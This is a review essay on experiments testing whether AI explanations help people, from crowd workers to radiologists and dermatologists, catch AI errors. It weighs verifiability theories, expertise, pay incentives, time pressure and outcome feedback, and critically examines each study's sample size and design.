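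Lai and Tan's other figures also support this. People who saw the real heatmap followed the AI 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. Together with the AI's accuracy, these numbers imply that they accepted about 79% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The real heatmap did increase acceptance more than the random one, so people may have learned something from the words. But most of the benefit in this experiment could come from deference to an AI that was much better than they were, which helps people catch fake reviews but does little to help them catch the AI's errors.

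The near-zero averages for product reviews also hide some changes in accuracy. Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting words that supported the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the highlighting lowered accuracy on beer reviews but raised it by about five points on book reviews. They suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to be wary of the AI. Even similar tasks can differ in whether people can spot the AI's errors.

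Relative skill also matters beyond these experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis, found that the strongest predictor of whether AI improved people's performance was whether the person or the AI did the task better alone. The benefit also varied with the type of data and output. People gained more when the AI gave explanations (*p* = .002), though the comparison is with people who had no AI advice.

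### Can people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler theory, that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If the AI says only that there is a route to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many mathematical problems are also slow to find but quick to check.

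Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. If the AI draws a route that crosses a wall, its explanation is wrong, but a valid route might still exist. If the maze has three exits and the person must say which is closest, Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. ChatGPT-5's comments in the logic experiment were somewhat similar because they covered all four options, which might be one reason they worked better than the expert's explanations. However, when Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's top two answers to LSAT questions, it did not help.

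On this view, the type of explanation matters less than whether it lets a person check the AI's answer without doing the whole task. An AI that says Einstein was born in Ulm can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, and the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. An AI that calls a film review positive can also highlight text, such as praise for the special effects, but the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review.

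Explanations that only describe the AI's reasoning can fail in two ways. People may trust a wrong answer because the AI's reason for it is plausible, or reject a right answer because the AI's reason for it is bad. Fok and Weld therefore think that when people are deciding an individual case, it is largely irrelevant whether an explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning. A proof, for example, would let people check an answer even if the AI had guessed it. Fok and Weld accept, however, that accurate explanations may be valuable for finding faults in a system.

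To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five results where it did, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such advantage. In the remaining three, people with AI did better than either alone, but they did equally well without the explanations.

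This split is clean, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. They also set a demanding standard. They count the hotel-review experiment as a failure because people shown the AI's answer with heatmaps scored 72.5%, while the AI alone scored 87%. Yet those people scored about ten points higher than people shown only the answer, and Guo and colleagues count the same experiment as a success. The studies seem to conflict partly because researchers disagree about whether people given explanations should outperform the AI itself or only people given unexplained advice.

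### Can explanations help without verification?

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations don't have to be verifiable. They say an explanation can be useful if it is merely correlated with whether the AI is right, because people can combine it with what they know about the case.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 65% of the time. In four cases out of five, the AI's reasons make sense to the person, and in those cases it is right 90% of the time. In the other fifth, the reasons look odd and the AI is right only 40% of the time. If the person follows the AI when its reasons make sense and otherwise decides alone, they will be right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85% of cases. That is better than either would do alone, and the person doesn't have to verify any of the AI's answers.

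So verification is not strictly necessary. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can expose an obvious flaw, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They doubt that explanations do this often. The hotel review results are consistent with that doubt, since people followed the AI's wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones.

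The dispute matters most for tasks where nobody can verify the answer when the decision is made, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld expect explanations to help very little with such predictions. If Guo and colleagues are right, explanations could still help, provided that the person has relevant knowledge and the AI's reasons look different when it is wrong. Being able to check an answer helps only if people do check it, and whether they do depends on the effort required and what is at stake.

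Both theories were built largely on known results, so predicting the results of new experiments is a better test. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with crowd workers in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They adapted SHAP, a common feature-attribution method, to highlight information people had not already used in their own decisions. People who saw both the standard and adapted versions reduced their errors more, compared with working alone, than people who saw only standard SHAP or no explanation. This supports the idea that explanations should supply what people are missing, although the group that improved most also saw more information than the others.

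## Do experts benefit more or less than novices?

Experts should be better at noticing when an AI's reasons are bad, but they also make fewer mistakes for an explanation to correct. Some researchers have reported larger gains for novices, others larger gains for experts, and others no link with experience. Much of this disagreement comes from small samples and different definitions of "expertise".

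### What counts as expertise

Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, such as a radiologist's training in reading X-rays. It can also mean knowledge of AI, such as understanding what a heatmap does and doesn't show, or experience with a particular system.

Experts make fewer mistakes for an AI to correct, but they are more likely to know enough to judge its reasons. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, a novice working alone in 60% and an expert in 90%, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Accepting the AI's advice would correct the novice's mistake in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, but the expert's in only 8%. It would replace a right answer with a wrong one in 12% of cases for the novice and 18% for the expert. An explanation that made both of them readier to accept any advice would therefore help the novice and harm the expert. Even if an explanation let them tell right advice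 from wrong perfectly, the expert could gain at most 8 percentage points over working alone, while the novice could gain 32.

Knowledge of AI should help people read an explanation correctly, though it might also make them trust the system more. Experience with a system could teach people which cases it gets wrong, but could also make them complacent after a long run of correct advice.

### X-rays and scans

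Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis and said whether they agreed with it. Half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. Some doctors believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from a radiologist.

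The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (*p* = .042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (*p* = .120). The 2.25-point difference between these gains is well within chance, so the results don't show that non-experts benefit more. The *p*-values imply standard errors of roughly 2.8 and 2.2 points for the two gains, which give a standard error of about 3.6 points for the difference.

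The non-radiologists lacked specialist training, but they had practised slightly longer on average than the radiologists (10.8 years against 9.5), and years of experience did not predict accuracy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) is therefore wrong to cite the result as showing that clinicians with less experience benefited most.

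The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time when given arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them a lot too.

A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct. Doctors scored as accurate whenever they agreed with it, so arrows that only made them more likely to defer would have looked as useful as arrows that helped them see the problem. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal system. They report that participants in their earlier study, which used the same X-rays, often failed to dismiss wrong advice.

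Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include wrong advice. They gave 20 published cases to 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. One group had no help. The others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

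However, the groups did not get equally good advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways, with different results. Step-by-step reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right (*p* = .016). But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases on which every format was right or every format was wrong. The second check also removed the cases on which the advice differed most, so it could have missed a real effect.

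Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that explained reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare diagnosis. With the list of five diagnoses, they gave its wrong first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so this comparison is rough, but specialist training clearly did not stop these radiologists from following bad advice.

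### Skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of lay people and doctors. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without AI.

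| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would lower overall accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

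One of the misleading explanations was for an irregular but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma. The text pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a recognised warning sign. A lay person has little way of knowing how much weight to give that sign.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, physicians who saw the written explanations benefited whether or not the AI was right. But the explanations don't seem to have added anything. Digital Health Insights reports improvements of 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

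These results may mean that medical training protects people from persuasive explanations, but they may also reflect the physicians' much harder task. Xu and colleagues say the two experiments are not directly comparable. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, compared with 70% for lay people, so they had few correct answers to abandon, and wrong advice could hardly lower their scores however much they believed it. Physicians were not fully protected, because in both experiments wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own decision. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

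Specialists can be just as vulnerable as novices when a wrong answer seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 written questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

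In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians who judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who judged that at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

This complicates Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. These physicians checked the sources, and doing so misled them. But the comparison was not randomised, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Someone already inclined to accept the AI's answer may be more likely to see support for it in a source. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations.

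Among specialists, the benefit of explanations doesn't seem to depend much on experience. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The correlation between experience and this gain was −0.08 among the 61 dermatologists analyzed. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.18, so the benefit might still fall or rise modestly with experience.

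### Tutors, kidney specialists and sleep scorers

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising effort instead of just saying "good job". The AI was right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that over-reliance averaged 66% for the tutors and 74% for the online participants.

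Those averages include a condition with no AI, in which "over-relying" only meant making the same mistake the AI would have made. Across the four conditions with AI advice, the figures are about 70% and 80%. Written reasons increased over-reliance (*p* = .004), by roughly eight points among the tutors and four among the online participants, without significantly improving either group's accuracy.

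The tutors' greater resistance to wrong advice may not reflect expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the online participants. They also rejected more of the AI's correct advice, so they were slightly less accurate overall. People who are less willing to follow an AI would show this pattern even if they were no better at spotting its errors.

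In the nephrology study from *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), clinicians predicted whether kidney patients would die within a year, with and without an AI system that displayed risk trends, important factors and a written summary. With the system, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among juniors. The study was small, so these results are weak evidence that explanations help experts and harm novices.

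But there were only five seniors and three juniors, and each person judged five cases with the AI and five without. The juniors' drop was therefore only two decisions, from 11 correct out of 15 to nine. Neither change was statistically significant (*p* = .253 and *p* = .580). The labels are also doubtful, because only one of the eight, a resident, had five years' experience or less. The other two "juniors" were probably the nurses in the group, who each had 11 to 15 years. The study also compared AI support with no AI, rather than with AI-only support.

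*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has the same limitation. It reports that groups of ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors both improved with AI predictions and explanations. The specialists' sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the other doctors' rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

Kraft and colleagues did include AI-only support, in a study of eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. When the scorers used the AI to check their finished work, a transparent version improved their median performance at identifying arousals by about 30% over a version that gave only its predictions. The transparent version took longer to use, but seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. The transparent version also displayed the AI's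 confidence and its threshold for reporting an arousal, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. This is encouraging evidence from professionals doing their real job, but the study had only eight of them and no novices for comparison.

### Knowledge of AI and experience with a system

Much less research covers the other kinds of expertise. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people the charts that explanation methods produce, with and without a plain-language description by a language model. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. People who had seen the fewest such charts gained the most. But the experiment did not measure whether the descriptions improved people's decisions.

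In the X-ray study, doctors who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more accurate. All of the advice was correct, so they may simply have been more willing to agree with it.

Evidence on long-term use comes mainly from hospital records. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read over twelve years, during which their hospital system introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year, compared with 16% overall. They may have come to trust the system as they got used to it, but changes in the software, the patients or the staff could also account for the difference. The figures also concern AI advice in general, so they can't show whether experienced users still read explanations or benefit from them.

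### Who takes part, and who has to oversee AI

Organisations usually have trained staff oversee an AI, but researchers mostly study lay people, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. For example, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) had 288 online participants each decide on eight loan applications, a job that a bank would give to trained employees. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that only about 5% of evaluations of explanation methods test real users on their real tasks.

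Studies of professionals tend to be very small. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review of explainable AI in medicine whose studies averaged 8.3 participants. Its own survey had 33, mostly physicians with some medical students. Of these, 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, yet participants trusted half of the false diagnoses they saw. Professionals' wish for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations will help them catch errors.

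Results from lay people could mislead a regulator in either direction. They may exaggerate the benefits, because lay people usually have more mistakes to correct, or hide benefits, because people who don't know a subject can't judge whether the AI's reasons make sense. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Wang and Yin (2022) in which explanations of how much each factor contributed to a prediction worked better when people had some knowledge of the task.

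The finding that lay people accept wrong advice transfers better to experts, at least as a warning. Dermatologists and radiologists also accepted wrong advice in the studies above. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes another study in which clinicians failed to catch bad advice even with an explanation of the model's logic. Researchers have not established that a hospital can rely on its staff's training to protect them from this mistake.

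Results from professionals are a poor guide to how the public will use explanations. A dermatologist can check a written explanation against years of experience with patients, while someone using a phone app to check a mole may have only the explanation to rely on. Evidence that doctors can use an explanation safely would not justify giving the same explanation to patients.

Studies define "expert" differently. Gaube and colleagues classed doctors in internal and emergency medicine as non-experts because they were not radiologists. Xu and colleagues classed primary care physicians, who were not dermatologists, as experts because they were not lay people. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "experts" after testing doctors with fairly similar knowledge of the task.

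### Which patterns hold up

The most consistent finding is that AI advice tends to make both trained and untrained people more accurate, though wrong advice can mislead both. Explanations increased over-reliance among lay people judging moles and among both groups in the tutoring study. It is much less certain whether explanations help novices more than experts. A good test would give both groups the same task, compare AI advice with and without explanations, and include some wrong advice.

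| Study | People compared | Same task | AI-only comparison | Wrong advice included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists, 117 other doctors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians, 623 lay people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 47 tutors, 48 online participants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 senior and 3 junior clinicians | Yes | No | Yes |

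Only the tutoring study meets all three conditions, and its supposed experts were no better at the task than its novices. The claim that novices gain more from explanations rests mainly on the X-ray study, where the difference could have been due to chance, and the claim that experts gain more rests on eight people in one kidney department.

Comparing how much experts and novices gain from explanations takes far more people than testing whether explanations work, because researchers have to estimate two gains and chance affects both. If each condition uses separate people, each of the four groups needs twice as many as the earlier sample-size formula gives, where *d* is now the difference between the two gains. Detecting a moderate difference of 0.5 would take about 125 people per group, or 250 experts in total. A small difference of 0.2 would take nearly 1,600 experts. Having each person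 judge cases both with and without explanations would reduce these numbers, but studies with eight or nine professionals would still be much too small.

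## Do incentives and feedback change the result?

An explanation can't help a participant who doesn't read it, and someone judging dozens of cases for a few dollars may reasonably decide that reading it isn't worth the effort. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 47 described a bonus on top of base pay, and roughly 40 described only base pay, which is the same whether or not a participant catches the AI's errors. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts.

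Paying people more for accuracy changes how they use AI advice, but not always for the better. Feedback on the correct answers might make explanations more useful, though the best experiment on this so far found no benefit.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice. People can solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or save effort by accepting the advice unchecked. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

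Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a similar idea into a formula. Someone who weighs money against effort will accept the AI's advice when

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

where *P*<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the AI is right and *P*<sub>H</sub> is the person's chance of being right if they work out the answer. The reward for a right answer is *γ*, the penalty for a wrong one is *β*, and *λ* is the cost of the effort, in the same units as the money.

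Suppose a right answer earns 10p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person values the effort of working out the answer at 2p. The AI is right 70% of the time, and the person would be right 85% of the time. Accepting the advice earns 7p on average. Working out the answer earns 8.5p, or 6.5p after subtracting the effort, so the person does better by accepting advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Doubling the reward would make working out the answer the better choice, and so would an explanation that halved the effort.

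### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 crowd workers. Each participant had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route to its chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, drawing the route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the smaller ones, which people could solve without much trouble. The second experiment gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which made the explanation harder to use. People accepted more wrong advice with the list than with the drawing, and the list was no better than no explanation. In the third experiment, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15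 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half. They accepted less wrong advice at the higher rate. Drawing the route had a larger effect than the fifty-fold rise in pay (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models). However, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested pay and explanations separately, so the result doesn't show whether people made more use of the explanation when they were paid more. Each person also probably saw only two wrong recommendations at each rate.

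In the last experiment, people could give up part of a possible reward to get an easier version of the task. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth at most ten cents, but their choices fit the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

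These experiments are good evidence that effort matters. Effort could also explain some earlier results, since a long written argument about a logic question may take as much work to check as the question takes to answer. But mazes suit explanations unusually well, because a route that goes through a wall is plainly wrong. A heatmap on a scan or a list of reasons for refusing a loan seldom contains such an obvious mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were "perfect" in a way that real ones are not, and that some participants enjoyed the mazes.

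### When higher stakes don't help

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that people accepted more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, which would shrink if they fell below 90%. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis when they had the AI's help, but were no more accurate.

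This is weak evidence that high stakes cause over-reliance. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the two groups differed in the size of the bonus, the accuracy required and the description of the disease. Both groups also typically gave the diagnoses the highest importance rating, so the higher stakes may not have made people care more. But the result does show that extra effort needn't reduce over-reliance. Johnson suggests that people who found it hard to confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. They had no explanation to check, and no sign of a mistake as clear as a route through a wall.

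Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both stakes and explanations. They asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from an AI that judged half of the reviews correctly. One group saw no explanations, one saw highlighted words, and one read reasons written by ChatGPT. Everyone could earn 50 cents for each correct decision. On a third of the reviews they would also lose 80 cents for each mistake, and on another third they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

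The threat of losing money did not help people reject wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people without explanations became about 6% less likely to keep a correct first answer, and people with ChatGPT's explanations became about 8% less likely. People can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so taking more care may not have helped them much. The time limit did more harm. It made people who read ChatGPT's explanations worse at both adopting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, although the explanations still raised accuracy overall. These people usually took about 30 seconds even without a limit, but with a timer on the screen they took about 20.

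*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when money was at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often, and those with access to it answered more questions correctly. In one of the experiments, though, access to the advice lowered accuracy whether or not money was at stake.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could encourage people to think for themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payment. The figures in the table are percentages.

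| Pay for a correct answer | AI's answer accepted outright | Correct, all photographs | Correct, where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5 | 64.3 | 49.9 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13.0 | 63.2 | 48.2 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9 | 65.3 | 57.3 |

The bonuses clearly made people less willing to accept the AI's answer outright, but it is much less certain that they improved decisions. Holstein and colleagues report the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% as highly significant but give its effect size as 0.25. With 60 people per group, that corresponds to a *t* value of about 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

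The bonus on every photograph also led some people to choose to "solve" a photograph and then enter the AI's answer to collect the extra money. This seemed to happen 45% of the time, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted copying the AI's answer. An employer who rewards staff for disagreeing with an AI, or for recording that they checked it, could have the same problem.

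### Did participants know what counted as a good decision?

Even a well-paid participant can't aim for the best decision without knowing how the researchers will judge it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that participants need to understand the decision problem, which consists of an uncertain state (whether a borrower will repay), signals about that state (the application and the AI's advice), a set of possible actions and a rule for scoring them. Participants also need to know how the signals relate to the state, for example how often borrowers default and how often the AI is right.

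Suppose two people see the same loan application. The AI recommends approval and estimates an 80% chance that the borrower will repay. Nobody has told them how the researchers will score mistakes. Ana assumes that all mistakes count equally, so she approves the loan. Ben imagines he is a banker who loses five times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. He refuses the loan because approving has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1, while refusing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

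The researchers will record that Ana over-relied on the AI if the borrower defaults, or that Ben under-relied on it if the borrower repays. Yet both made the best decision for the problem they thought they had. If the researchers had told them how mistakes would be scored, Ana and Ben would have had reason to make the same choice.

Hullman and colleagues checked for this problem in a sample of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their definition applied to 39 of these, and in all 39 the researchers had concluded that people decided badly in some way. Participants got enough information to identify the best decision in only 10 of the 39, and in three of those only some of the groups did. Fourteen of the 39 paid participants a flat amount. Only seven used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their decisions.

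The audit undermines many claims that people are irrational or biased when they use AI, but it weakens comparisons between groups much less. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations and those people accept more wrong advice, the explanations caused the increase, even if accepting the advice was reasonable given what people knew. That increase matters to a hospital that relies on staff to catch errors, whether or not anyone reasoned badly.

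### Why a bonus may have little effect

Some researchers doubt that bonuses motivate participants much. Hullman and colleagues reply that even a perfectly rational participant may have little reason to respond to a bonus, because the information they are given may hardly improve their expected score. They draw on *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which measures the value of information as described earlier, by how much it could raise an ideal reasoner's average score.

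In an example from Wu and colleagues, a participant decides each night whether to salt a car park. The participant loses 100 points for failing to salt before a freeze and 10 for salting needlessly. It freezes on about 8% of nights, so someone who never looks at the forecast should never salt, and loses an average of about 8 points a night. Someone who reads every forecast and acts on it perfectly loses about 5.7. Reading the forecast therefore saves only about 2.3 points a night, even though the worst mistake loses 100.

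Explanations can be worth even less. If a right answer earns 10 cents and an explanation raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, reading it is worth a fifth of a cent per case, or six cents over 30 cases. Doubling the bonus would add another six cents. The higher rate in the maze experiment was unusually generous. The AI was probably wrong on a quarter of those mazes, so a participant who corrected all its errors would have earned about 12 cents more per maze than one who always accepted its advice.

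When a bonus fails to improve decisions, people may be unable to use the explanation, or they may have decided that it isn't worth their time. Researchers can better distinguish these two cases if they calculate, before running the experiment, how much using the explanation could raise participants' pay.

### Does feedback make explanations more useful?

Outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case, could help them learn when to believe an explanation. Someone judging loans might notice that the AI is usually wrong when its main reason is the applicant's postcode. Without feedback, they could see many such cases without learning this.

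Berger and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. A negative effect size here means that people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| | Effect size | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

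The gap is large, and feedback had no clear effect in studies without explanations. Both results fit the idea that people need feedback to learn how to use explanations. However, the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so even that combination may not beat the human or the AI, whichever does better alone. The −0.31 figure also doesn't show that explanations did harm, because it isn't a comparison with AI-only support.

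A more serious limitation is that only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none varied it experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or less accurate AI systems, and either choice could produce the same pattern. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other feature of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. That is reassuring, but 10 studies are too few to rule out other differences between studies as the cause, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments.

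*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports the kind of experiment that was missing from those 74 studies. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, and they earned more money for more accurate predictions. The researchers randomly assigned them to get feedback or not, and to see no explanation, a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, or a chart of the factors behind each individual prediction.

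Feedback made people follow the AI's advice more closely in both experiments, but it improved accuracy significantly in only one. Explanations did not improve accuracy, and combining them with feedback brought no detectable extra benefit. With feedback, more predictions went further than the AI had suggested (21%, up from 8%), and more moved in the opposite direction (7%, up from 3%). Ahn and colleagues found that people were more likely to go against the AI if following it on an earlier case had made them do worse.

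This is stronger causal evidence than the re-analysis, and it counts against the idea that feedback generally makes explanations work. It doesn't settle the question for other tasks. Participants got feedback on only a dozen couples, including two for practice, and whether two strangers want to meet again depends partly on luck. Good advice about a couple can still turn out to be wrong, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the AI's reasons were sound. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to work best when it is prompt and accurate and people can see the features that predict the answer. A test on a task like that, with hundreds of cases, would be much more informative.

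### Incentives at work

Professionals have more at stake than crowd workers, but not necessarily more reason to check an AI's advice. Suppose a radiologist reads 120 scans a day. Spending 30 seconds on an explanation for each would take an hour, and a radiologist with a full list may have to take that hour from reading the scans. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as areas of particular concern because large caseloads and time pressure leave little time for checking.

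*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) tested 28 participants in a pathology experiment. Time pressure increased their reliance on AI advice, measured by how far they moved towards it, from 0.49 to 0.55 (*p* = .005). This fits the effort account, though relying more on an AI does no harm when the AI is right. There is less field evidence, and the hospital records described earlier don't show whether workload affected how often radiologists rejected the AI's findings.

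The reward for checking also shrinks as an AI improves. If a system is wrong once in a thousand cases and each check takes 30 seconds, a person will spend more than eight hours on checks for every error they could catch. A hospital may find that well worth the time if the error would kill a patient. But the person doing the checks will see almost no benefit from day to day, and an employer who judges them by the number of cases they finish will see checking as slow work. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, people who earned a bonus for solving the harder photographs got through fewer of them in the time allowed.

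Liability can improve or worsen people's decisions about when to follow AI. The formula above assumes that the penalty for a mistake is the same whether or not the person followed the AI, which may not be true at work. Suppose a doctor would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, but colleagues and courts would blame the doctor three times as heavily for a mistake made against the AI's advice. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for following the AI and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for overriding it. A doctor who wanted to avoid blame would follow the less accurate AI, and raising both penalties in proportion would strengthen that incentive. Haduong and Smith describe a survey by Gazit and colleagues (2023) in which pressure from responsibility made managers rely on AI less appropriately, although the managers reported what they would do and were not observed at work.

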